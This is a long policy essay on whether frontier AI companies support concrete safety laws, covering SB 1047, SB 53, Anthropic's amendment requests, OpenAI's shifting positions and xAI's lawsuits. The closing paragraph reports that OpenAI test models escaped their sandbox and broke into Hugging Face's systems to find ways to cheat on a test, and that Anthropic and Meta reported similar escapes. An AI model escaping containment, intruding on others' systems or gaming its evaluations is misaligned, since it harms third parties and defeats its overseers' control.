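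Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began the letter by restating the company's support for federal regulation. He argued that AI was driving California's economic growth and that the bill would threaten it. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive away talent, and wrote that a "clear federal framework" would help the United States stay ahead of rivals such as China. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported that he also raised concerns about national security.

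Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill was workable. He also pointed out that SB 1047 would cover developers doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. That weakens the prediction that companies would leave the state, at least for those that want to keep Californian customers.

In Brussels, OpenAI had identified a specific amendment, explained what was wrong with it and proposed relying on another part of the law. The letter suggested no better wording, so it gave Wiener nothing to negotiate over. A defender could argue that a company has no reason to suggest changes if it thinks a state should not regulate frontier safety at all.

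Two days later Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from OpenAI, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) warned that companies racing to build more powerful systems might create a risk of unprecedented cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. The two also complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with this description of its position. The complaint about Altman rests on public statements, so anyone can check it without inside knowledge of the company. OpenAI's denial does not settle the matter, although Kwon's letter had at least given a reason for opposing the bill, that the rules should be federal.

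### How the bill compared with the 2023 proposal

SB 1047 was milder than Altman's proposal in the most important respect, because developers would not have needed permission to release a model. They would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, be able to shut their models down and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Those that didn't could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties. The bill also required outside audits, as Altman had proposed, and it applied only to very expensive models, which spared most small developers. A company willing to let an agency revoke its licence should have found much of this tolerable.

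SB 1047 was lighter than a licence, but it would also have left developers less certain whether they were complying. With a licence, a company knows before it releases a model that the regulator has approved it. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to judge for itself what counted as reasonable care, and might have learned in court that it had judged wrongly. A company could sensibly prefer a demanding regulator to that uncertainty. This would have been a good specific objection to the bill, but by Wiener's account OpenAI raised no specific objections.

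OpenAI also distinguishes between federal and state regulation. Altman had asked for a federal agency, and the company opposed a California bill partly because it was a state bill. This answer is incomplete because Altman did not tell senators in 2023 that only Congress should act, and his testimony gave no indication that OpenAI would object to a state rule.

### Altman's return to the Senate in 2025

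Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate hearing on the race with China to dominate AI. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and reported that he warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American AI.

Altman had reversed his position on pre-release requirements. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a news report that Altman said it would be "disastrous" for the industry if the law required developers to vet their systems before release. "Vetting" could mean testing by the developers or approval by a government agency. Altman had asked Congress to require both in 2023, so the remark contradicts his earlier proposal either way.

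Altman was also less supportive of official standards than he had been two years earlier, when he proposed mandatory safety standards and praised NIST's work. Asked whether NIST should set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He now favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which Mowshowitz took to mean no regulation at all, though Altman did not go that far. Almost any binding duty slows a developer at least slightly, so legislators cannot tell from the phrase which rules he would accept.

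The change was partly in keeping with Altman's earlier views. He had told Welch in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China make faster progress, and by 2025 he evidently gave that danger more weight. But he had also tied licensing to future, more capable systems. OpenAI's models had since become much more capable, so by his own reasoning the case for licensing had grown stronger, and a convincing explanation of the reversal would have to account for that.

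A change of mind that Altman revealed in May 2025 cannot excuse OpenAI's August 2024 letter unless the company had already given up on licensing by then and had told legislators.

### The post of September 2026

OpenAI changed direction again on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards work and monitor their models for misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that go against people's intentions. Lehane wanted governments to set shared limits for when development should slow or stop.

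Much of this resembles what Altman proposed in 2023, including outside checks, rules that depend on a model's capabilities and lighter treatment for small developers, but it leaves out the licensing agency he wanted. Lehane said that OpenAI would slow or stop its own work if the risk became unacceptable, but he did not ask for a law that would make the company wait for permission. Shared limits could come close to licensing if governments made them binding and checked them before each release, but the post does not include that level of detail.

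Lehane also endorsed four California bills. The legislature had already passed all four, but Newsom could still veto them.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks | The state and the organisations |
| AB 1405 | Make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence and transparency | Auditors |
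| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Chatbot companies, potentially including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Make companies that sell synthetic genes, or machines for producing them, follow federal screening standards | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers |

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He did not identify those bills or say that OpenAI had opposed any of the four.

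As evidence of the jump, he cited the capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. He also quoted a call for "extreme caution" by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. The jump is a better reason for some of the bills than for others. More capable models make it more urgent to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA and to have competent outsiders who can assess the models. They have less to do with parental controls on chatbots, although OpenAI had already signalled its support for that bill.

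The endorsements are fairly weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a costly rule. Two of the bills mainly bind other businesses. SB 813, as Lehane describes it, creates a system for recognising assessors but does not require developers to hire them. SB 1119 could impose real costs on OpenAI, but he presents it as building on protections the company already offers. The endorsements also came too late to affect the legislature's votes, though they could still influence Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047.

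Lehane's general position on state regulation matters more. He wrote that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". In 2024, when Congress had not acted either, OpenAI had told Wiener that frontier safety was a job for the federal government. Lehane still preferred national rules, especially for technical assessments that give outsiders access to sensitive information. He hoped that matching state laws would lead to national ones, a strategy OpenAI calls reverse federalism. But given this view, OpenAI can no longer consistently oppose a safety bill just because it comes from a state.

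OpenAI could answer that waiting for Congress was reasonable in 2024, when models were weaker, but had become too dangerous by 2026. That position is consistent, but it concedes that Wiener was right about the need for states to act and was at worst two years early.

### Applying the premises

The first premise of the charge is true for 2023. Altman asked for binding rules on future frontier models at the hearing and twice in writing, though the phrase "licensing or registration" could also mean something much lighter than a licence. The third premise is true for SB 1047, because OpenAI opposed the bill in its own name and without conditions.

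The second premise, that the bill's rules were of the kind the company had asked for or milder, is more disputable. The critics have the better case on strictness, because SB 1047 would have let developers decide whether to release their models. OpenAI can fairly say that it had asked for a different kind of rule from a different government. But a company willing to let a federal agency shut it down needs a good reason to reject a lighter duty from California. The fourth premise concerns whether national security or the burden of conflicting rules was such a reason.

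The charge holds for the years before the September post. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's general support for regulation was a poor guide to how it would treat a particular rule. A legislator who relied on Altman's testimony would have wrongly expected OpenAI to negotiate over SB 1047, and by May 2025 Altman had rejected the central part of his own proposal. He may still have been sincere in 2023 and later decided that the race with China, or the cost of complying with a real bill, mattered more.

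OpenAI's shift in 2026 looks most like a change of mind. The company acknowledged that it had reconsidered, gave a reason and endorsed specific bills, which gives legislators more information than a general call for regulation would. However, in less than three and a half years it had gone from requesting licences to resisting pre-release rules, and then to asking for mandatory national requirements. Its position in September 2026 is therefore only weak evidence of where it will stand when a demanding bill comes to a vote. Lehane promised support for serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". By that standard, if OpenAI opposes such a bill, it will need to show that the bill's faults outweigh its benefits.

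## The drafting defence: objections to SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

According to Wiener, OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 criticised none of the bill's provisions. Other opponents did criticise its wording, and reasonably argued that a company can want regulation and still oppose a badly written bill. SB 1047 is an unusually good test of this defence because legislators rewrote much of the bill in August 2024, two weeks before the final votes, after Anthropic had sent them a detailed list of the changes it wanted.

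### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if the developer used more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on additional data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations but could not lower the dollar figures.

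The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight also counted, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime. So did other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

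Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check that the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, but the developer judged that risk itself and needed nobody's permission to release the model.

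From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Civil penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For any model big enough to be covered, those maximums were at least $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if the violation had harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. Before that point, the attorney general could seek an injunction ordering the developer to do something or stop doing it. A court deciding whether a developer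 had taken reasonable care would consider how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

The Government Operations Agency, an existing body, would have written rules on audits and computing thresholds, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would also have issued safety guidance that developers had to consider but did not have to follow.

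The bill protected employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Existing law mainly protected people who reported violations, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) explained. Legislators had expanded the bill's protection in June, shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter about AI's risks.

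Many objections concerned an earlier, stricter version of the bill. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described it in June, the bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee these developers and required AI and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. The state could have sought civil penalties even if no harm had occurred.

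### Which objections an amendment could meet

Meta made one of the more specific complaints in June 2024, when Rob Sherman, a policy executive there, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said there were no benchmarks for the bill's safety tests. This was a fair criticism of the testing duty, because a developer that must provide assurance needs to know which tests would be enough. Requiring sensible precautions instead of assurance could address it, and legislators did roughly that in August when they changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly committee defended even the earlier wording, saying that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

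Sherman also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta let others download and modify its models, and a developer that does this cannot recall a model or control what others do with it. Critics with less commercially at stake had similar worries. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open software and models, told Wiener that they supported responsible development but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community.

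Legislators could meet only part of this objection. They limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from a developer's duties. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with a covered model after downloading it. Exempting open models from that duty would have satisfied Meta but left one of the main dangers unaddressed, since a person who wanted help with a weapon could download a model and remove its safeguards.

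The final text of SB 1047 seems to contain a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheap fine-tuning, the kind a malicious user would be most likely to do. A few words would have fixed the error, but developers of open models had little reason to complain because it made the bill less burdensome for them.

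Google objected more broadly, telling lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). That statement doesn't mention a specific provision, so legislators could not have answered it by amending one. However, Google left room for changes by filing its position as "oppose unless amended".

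Trade groups objected to both the bill's drafting and its approach. In a joint letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, complained of uncertainty about which models the bill covered. Legislators could have removed this uncertainty by fixing the computing threshold permanently, but the law would then have become outdated. NetChoice also called the harms in the bill "theoretical", and no amendment can satisfy someone who thinks the danger is not real. In Congress, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also objected to the approach. They credited the August amendments with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems with the bill's "underlying construct".

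Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, criticised the bill but wanted some of what was in it. After the veto he suggested that legislators consider audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately. They could easily have done this, and the bill's supporters could hold him to it when a narrower bill was introduced.

Newsom's reasons differed from the companies'. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so that strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Both criticisms concern the definition of a covered model, which an amendment could have changed. But extending the bill to smaller models would have made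 it stricter and brought in the start-ups that other opponents said they were trying to protect.

Newsom later signed SB 53, which has much lighter duties but uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, so it did not meet his first objection. This suggests that the threshold mattered less to him than his veto message implied, or that he objected to it only when heavy duties depended on it. In that message he did reject OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

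### Anthropic's fifteen requests

Anthropic made the most detailed criticism of the bill in a "support if amended" letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) endorsed what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier companies should have a safety protocol, be honest with the public about it and have an incentive to make it work. It objected to letting the state enforce the content of those protocols before any harm had occurred.

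Anthropic argued in the letter that nobody yet knew which precautions would work. Its leaders, including Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. State officials with less experience might require the wrong things if they wrote the standards.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish its own protocol. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought a developer should have a duty to try to prevent misuse because it can train a model to refuse. A court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its machines, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it.

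The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text. Calvin listed most of the changes at the time in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final text did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only over a missing or unimplemented protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Allowed civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions for any violation | Partly met |
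| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Listed it as one of four factors | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Abolished the division, but gave the agency power over thresholds, guidance and audit rules, under a larger board | Partly met |
| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped it | Met |
| Drop identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing | Kept them | Refused |
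| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protected reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept them in, but let them use the developer's reporting channel | Partly met |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | Required details of specific tests before release, not before training, but still enough for others to repeat them | Partly met |
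| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the duties that apply before release | Met |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed perjury and created no new crime | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all category | Kept the catch-all; duties gave way only where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract | Refused |
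| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Required publication, with the full version open to the attorney general | Met |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Set the limit at $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy | Met |
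| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

Legislators met six of Anthropic's fifteen requests, partly met five and refused four. The request about enforcement mattered most to the company.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, a week before the legislature's final votes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic now judged the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He placed the new text about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and he expected the burden on companies like his to be manageable. He saw great value in making developers tell the truth about their protocols, because at the time nothing stopped them from misleading the public about their safety tests.

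His two main remaining worries were that the agency's guidance and its binding rules for auditors might together bring back the rigid enforcement Anthropic had wanted to remove, and that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred. He thought the federal government might in theory be the best regulator but doubted that Congress would act in time. On the same day, OpenAI sent its letter preferring federal rules.

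Amodei's letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. This was consistent with Anthropic's position in July, when it promised support if legislators made all its changes and warned that it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. The letter gave Newsom a favourable assessment but no formal endorsement from the company whose requests had strongly influenced the final text.

### Repair or weakening

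Several of the August changes clearly fixed flaws in the bill. The uniform pricing requirement had little to do with preventing catastrophes. Requiring exact test plans before a training run also made little sense, since a run might last for months and developers would learn during it what they needed to test.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Developers would previously have sent their protocols and audit reports only to the Frontier Model Division, but the amended bill required them to publish redacted versions. It also made the state's rules for auditors binding and introduced penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

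The change in enforcement, however, weakened the bill. If a developer skipped the tests in its own protocol and released a model, but no harm or imminent danger followed, the state could have sought a large penalty under the earlier text. The final version let it ask a court to order compliance but not collect the civil penalty. Legislators went further here than Anthropic had asked, because Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that failed to implement its protocol.

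Anthropic's case for deterrence was strongest on the content of the rules. If experts were still working out how to test for catastrophic risks, a state that fixed the tests in 2024 might have locked in bad ones. But the threat of liability after a catastrophe does little to deter a company that the catastrophe would bankrupt anyway, and it cannot undo mass casualties. Anthropic's July letter counted it as an advantage that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but other people would have borne much of the risk.

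As a compromise, the bill could have let each company decide the content of its protocol but fined companies that failed to publish or follow theirs. This is close to Anthropic's original proposal and to what SB 53 did a year later. It would have avoided most of the rigidity that worried Anthropic without making the state wait for an accident before acting.

Some of the requests that legislators refused are harder to present as repairs to the drafting. Under Anthropic's wording, the bill would not have protected an employee who thought a model was dangerous if the company had followed its protocol and made no false statements about it. Yet a protocol can be inadequate, and in a new field the staff may be the first to notice. Anthropic feared that broad wording would encourage spurious complaints that leaked its intellectual property. That is a real risk to the company, but not a flaw in how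 the bill would prevent catastrophes. The arguments about the reporting deadline are more evenly balanced. Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract people who were still dealing with the incident. California's SB 53 has since generally allowed the longer period that Anthropic wanted, while New York and Illinois chose 72 hours.

Anthropic was not responsible for every change that weakened the bill. The June version would have created a kind of private licensing by requiring developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before putting a model on the market. The final text required only a yearly audit, and Anthropic's list of requests does not mention audits.

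### Which companies moved

Wiener said that the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). If those concerns had been the real reason companies opposed the bill, several of them should have softened their positions in late August.

Among the large developers that had raised drafting objections, only Anthropic clearly became more favourable to the bill after the amendments. Musk endorsed the bill later in August, but he had not been asking for amendments. OpenAI announced its opposition after the changes. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* described Google and Meta as disapproving of the bill, and neither company publicly supported it before the veto. On 23 August a coalition that included CCIA (2024),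 a trade association both companies belong to, sent legislators an updated letter that acknowledged the amendments but still opposed the bill.

The drafting defence gives Meta some excuse, because the amendments only partly dealt with its objection about open models. The defence is weaker for Google, whose public complaint was about California's general attractiveness to AI companies.

SB 53 provided a second test in 2025. It kept SB 1047's transparency duties but dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care. This time a Meta spokesperson, Jim Cullinan, said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and called SB 53 "a step in that direction", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Ball called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices", consistent with his earlier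 advice to break SB 1047 into pieces.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 outright on 8 September, while Newsom could still veto it, and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. Yet the new bill also lacked the shared liability for catastrophes that was central to Anthropic's 2024 proposal, so the company was evidently willing to accept a weaker law than it had proposed.

These reactions show that Meta and Ball did not oppose every rule for frontier developers. But SB 53 removed most of the heavy duties along with the disputed wording, so the reactions do not show whether bad drafting was the reason for their opposition in 2024. A company would welcome such a bill whether it had objected only to unclear standards or to any rule that might stop a release.

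### Two accounts of Anthropic's motive

The argument over Anthropic's aims in 2024 resumed in December 2026. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that the company's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier safety legislation, but that Anthropic now had to be judged by its actions. Amodei replied on 7 December in a long post that began with SB 1047. He strongly disagreed with Bullock's description of Anthropic's record, according to the Chinese translation of the post in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

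In Amodei's account, the original bill could not have become law, because he thought Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and all of them hated it far more than most legislation. Anthropic therefore looked for the strongest version that could pass. Amodei said he sketched several alternative structures, discussed them with the bill's sponsors and wrote most of the letter requesting amendments. He also called the governor to repeat Anthropic's position, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the post. He said the larger companies still found the amended bill too strict.

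Supporters of SB 1047 have disagreed about Anthropic's part in it. Some remembered the company as hesitant at first, then coming round to the bill after legislators listened to it. Others accused it of lobbying to weaken the bill, or even to kill it. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Wiener called Anthropic a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation in September 2025, although he was then relying on its support for SB 53.

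The documents from 2024 confirm a good deal of Amodei's account. In its July letter, Anthropic attributed the opposition largely to provisions outside the safety core and said that removing them "could broaden support" for the bill, so Amodei did not invent the aim of getting the bill passed when he gave his account two years later. OpenAI and the trade associations did oppose the amended version. The documents are also strong evidence against the accusation that Anthropic was trying to kill the bill. A company with that aim would be unlikely to have offered to support a version with real liability in it, or to have told the governor before the final votes that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

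Nobody can verify the telephone call, the drafting sessions or Amodei's private estimate of the chances from the published letters. His prediction of a veto is plausible, since Newsom vetoed even the milder version. But the veto message does not mention enforcement before harm, and Anthropic had mostly left alone the features that Newsom did criticise, so there is little sign that the amendments brought the bill closer to becoming law. The legislature did not need them either. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and it passed the final one by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

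Amodei's account is also incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic said that parts of the bill were wrong as well as unpopular. Amodei repeated this in September 2025, when he told KQED that precise testing requirements would have been too rigid and that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. Seeking the strongest bill that could pass does not easily explain why Anthropic wanted narrower whistleblower protection and a longer reporting deadline, both of which would have eased its own obligations. Most likely, Anthropic wanted a law, thought this one too prescriptive and used its bargaining position to lighten some duties that it disliked.

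That is far from proving the charge. Anthropic had not asked for licensing, and Amodei had said publicly in June 2024 that he thought the bill was premature. The company's objections were specific, and legislators could meet most of them without removing the bill's substance. When they met about half, Anthropic became more favourable to the bill.

Amodei also wrote in his August letter that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew more about what worked. In December 2026, a little over two years later, he said that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, and rules that could delay or block a dangerous release. The timing suggests that Anthropic's objection to prescriptive rules in 2024 was sincere. It also means that Anthropic can no longer oppose a bill containing such rules on the grounds that the field is too immature.

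## Endorsements by companies that may gain: Musk on SB 1047 and OpenAI on SB 53

Anthropic stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 in 2024, but Elon Musk, the head of a rival company, endorsed it. On 26 August, two days before the California Assembly voted, he wrote on X that the decision was "a tough call" but that the state "should probably pass" the bill. His post is a counterexample to the charge that frontier companies resist specific rules. But when a company stands to gain from a rule, or gives up nothing by endorsing it, its endorsement is weaker evidence that it would accept regulation.

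### Musk's endorsement of SB 1047

"For over 20 years, I have been an advocate for AI regulation," Musk wrote in the same post, according to TRT World's *Elon Musk urges California to pass bill requiring safety tests on AI* (2024). He compared AI with other technologies that might endanger the public. His calls for regulation went back at least a decade. In 2014 he told an audience at MIT that he was inclined to think AI needed regulatory oversight, and in 2017 he urged US state governors to regulate it before it did serious harm. Rivalry between OpenAI and Musk's company xAI cannot explain those early calls, because OpenAI did not exist in 2014 and Musk did not start xAI until 2023.

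*Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) pointed out that SB 1047 would also have applied to Musk's own company, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, despite his pledge to leave California. The bill would probably have meant more new work for xAI than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which had already published safety frameworks. xAI released the first draft of its framework in February 2025. Musk also disagreed with one of his backers. Fortune (2024) listed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had invested in xAI that spring, among the bill's opponents.

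Musk may have given up little by endorsing the bill. He did it in a social media post, and the word "probably" left him room to retreat. He also had a grudge against OpenAI, which had announced its opposition to the bill five days earlier. He had revived a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that same month, and the legal fighting continued for years. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Sceptics can also point out that in March 2023 Musk both signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful models and incorporated xAI to build them.

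The feud may explain when Musk spoke up, but it doesn't explain well why he supported the bill, which would have applied to both xAI and OpenAI. A company that is behind can gain from a rule that slows everyone only if the rule slows the leader more, and SB 1047 had no obvious provision that would have done that. The audits and safety protocols would have cost the two companies roughly the same amount, a heavier burden for xAI because it was smaller.

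### What xAI did afterwards

A year later, Musk could easily have repeated the endorsement with SB 53, which required much less of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of 11 September, lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters but does not list xAI as a supporter or an opponent. This silence fits badly with a strong wish for regulation, and also with a plan to burden OpenAI, because SB 53 would have bound OpenAI too.

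xAI did accept the law once it had passed. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework and wrote that it complied with the law. The company set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a biology and chemistry test, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. The second limit is remarkably lenient. SB 53 allows it, because developers choose their own limits.

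In June 2026 xAI (2026) issued a new version that has no numerical limits, cites European guidance and no longer names California's law. These changes leave less to hold xAI to.

The European guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the most advanced models. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign that chapter, but it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.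 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

xAI has fought two US state laws in court. California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed the day before he vetoed SB 1047, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, one day before it updated its framework to comply with SB 53. The company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its lawyers argued that the law took the company's property, forced it to speak and was too vague.

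In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. Its lawyers argued the appeal on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

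xAI's complaint has some legal substance. The Institute for Law & AI noted that AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, which could strengthen the claim that California is taking property the company had expected to keep secret. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. This makes it harder for xAI to argue that the law threatens the whole industry.

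The other lawsuit concerns a 2024 Colorado law that would require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. xAI made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was forcing it to change what its models express. In April 2026 the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. PPC Land (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. A Colorado bill then proposed removing the law's mandatory bias audits and disclosures and delaying the law until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

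xAI's behaviour follows a pattern. It goes along with rules about catastrophic risk and resists rules about training data, copyright and discrimination. Musk had justified his 2024 endorsement by the risk to the public, so a defender can say that he never asked for those other rules and that the lawsuits do not contradict him. But a legislator who had heard only that Musk was a lifelong advocate of "AI regulation" would have predicted xAI's conduct badly.

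xAI's legal arguments could also affect safety laws. CAIDP warned that a broad constitutional ruling against AB 2013 could limit later disclosure laws, and SB 53 is itself mostly a disclosure law. If courts treated building a model as protected expression, a developer could challenge a duty to build in safeguards, which SB 1047 would have imposed. A state might still win such a case, since it has a stronger interest in preventing mass casualties than in most other goals. Even so, xAI is arguing for a principle that would have made the bill Musk endorsed easier to attack.

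Musk was probably willing to let SB 1047 bind xAI. But he is not known to have followed up on his post in 2025 or 2026, so it is weak evidence of whether xAI would support the next safety bill.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on a test, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

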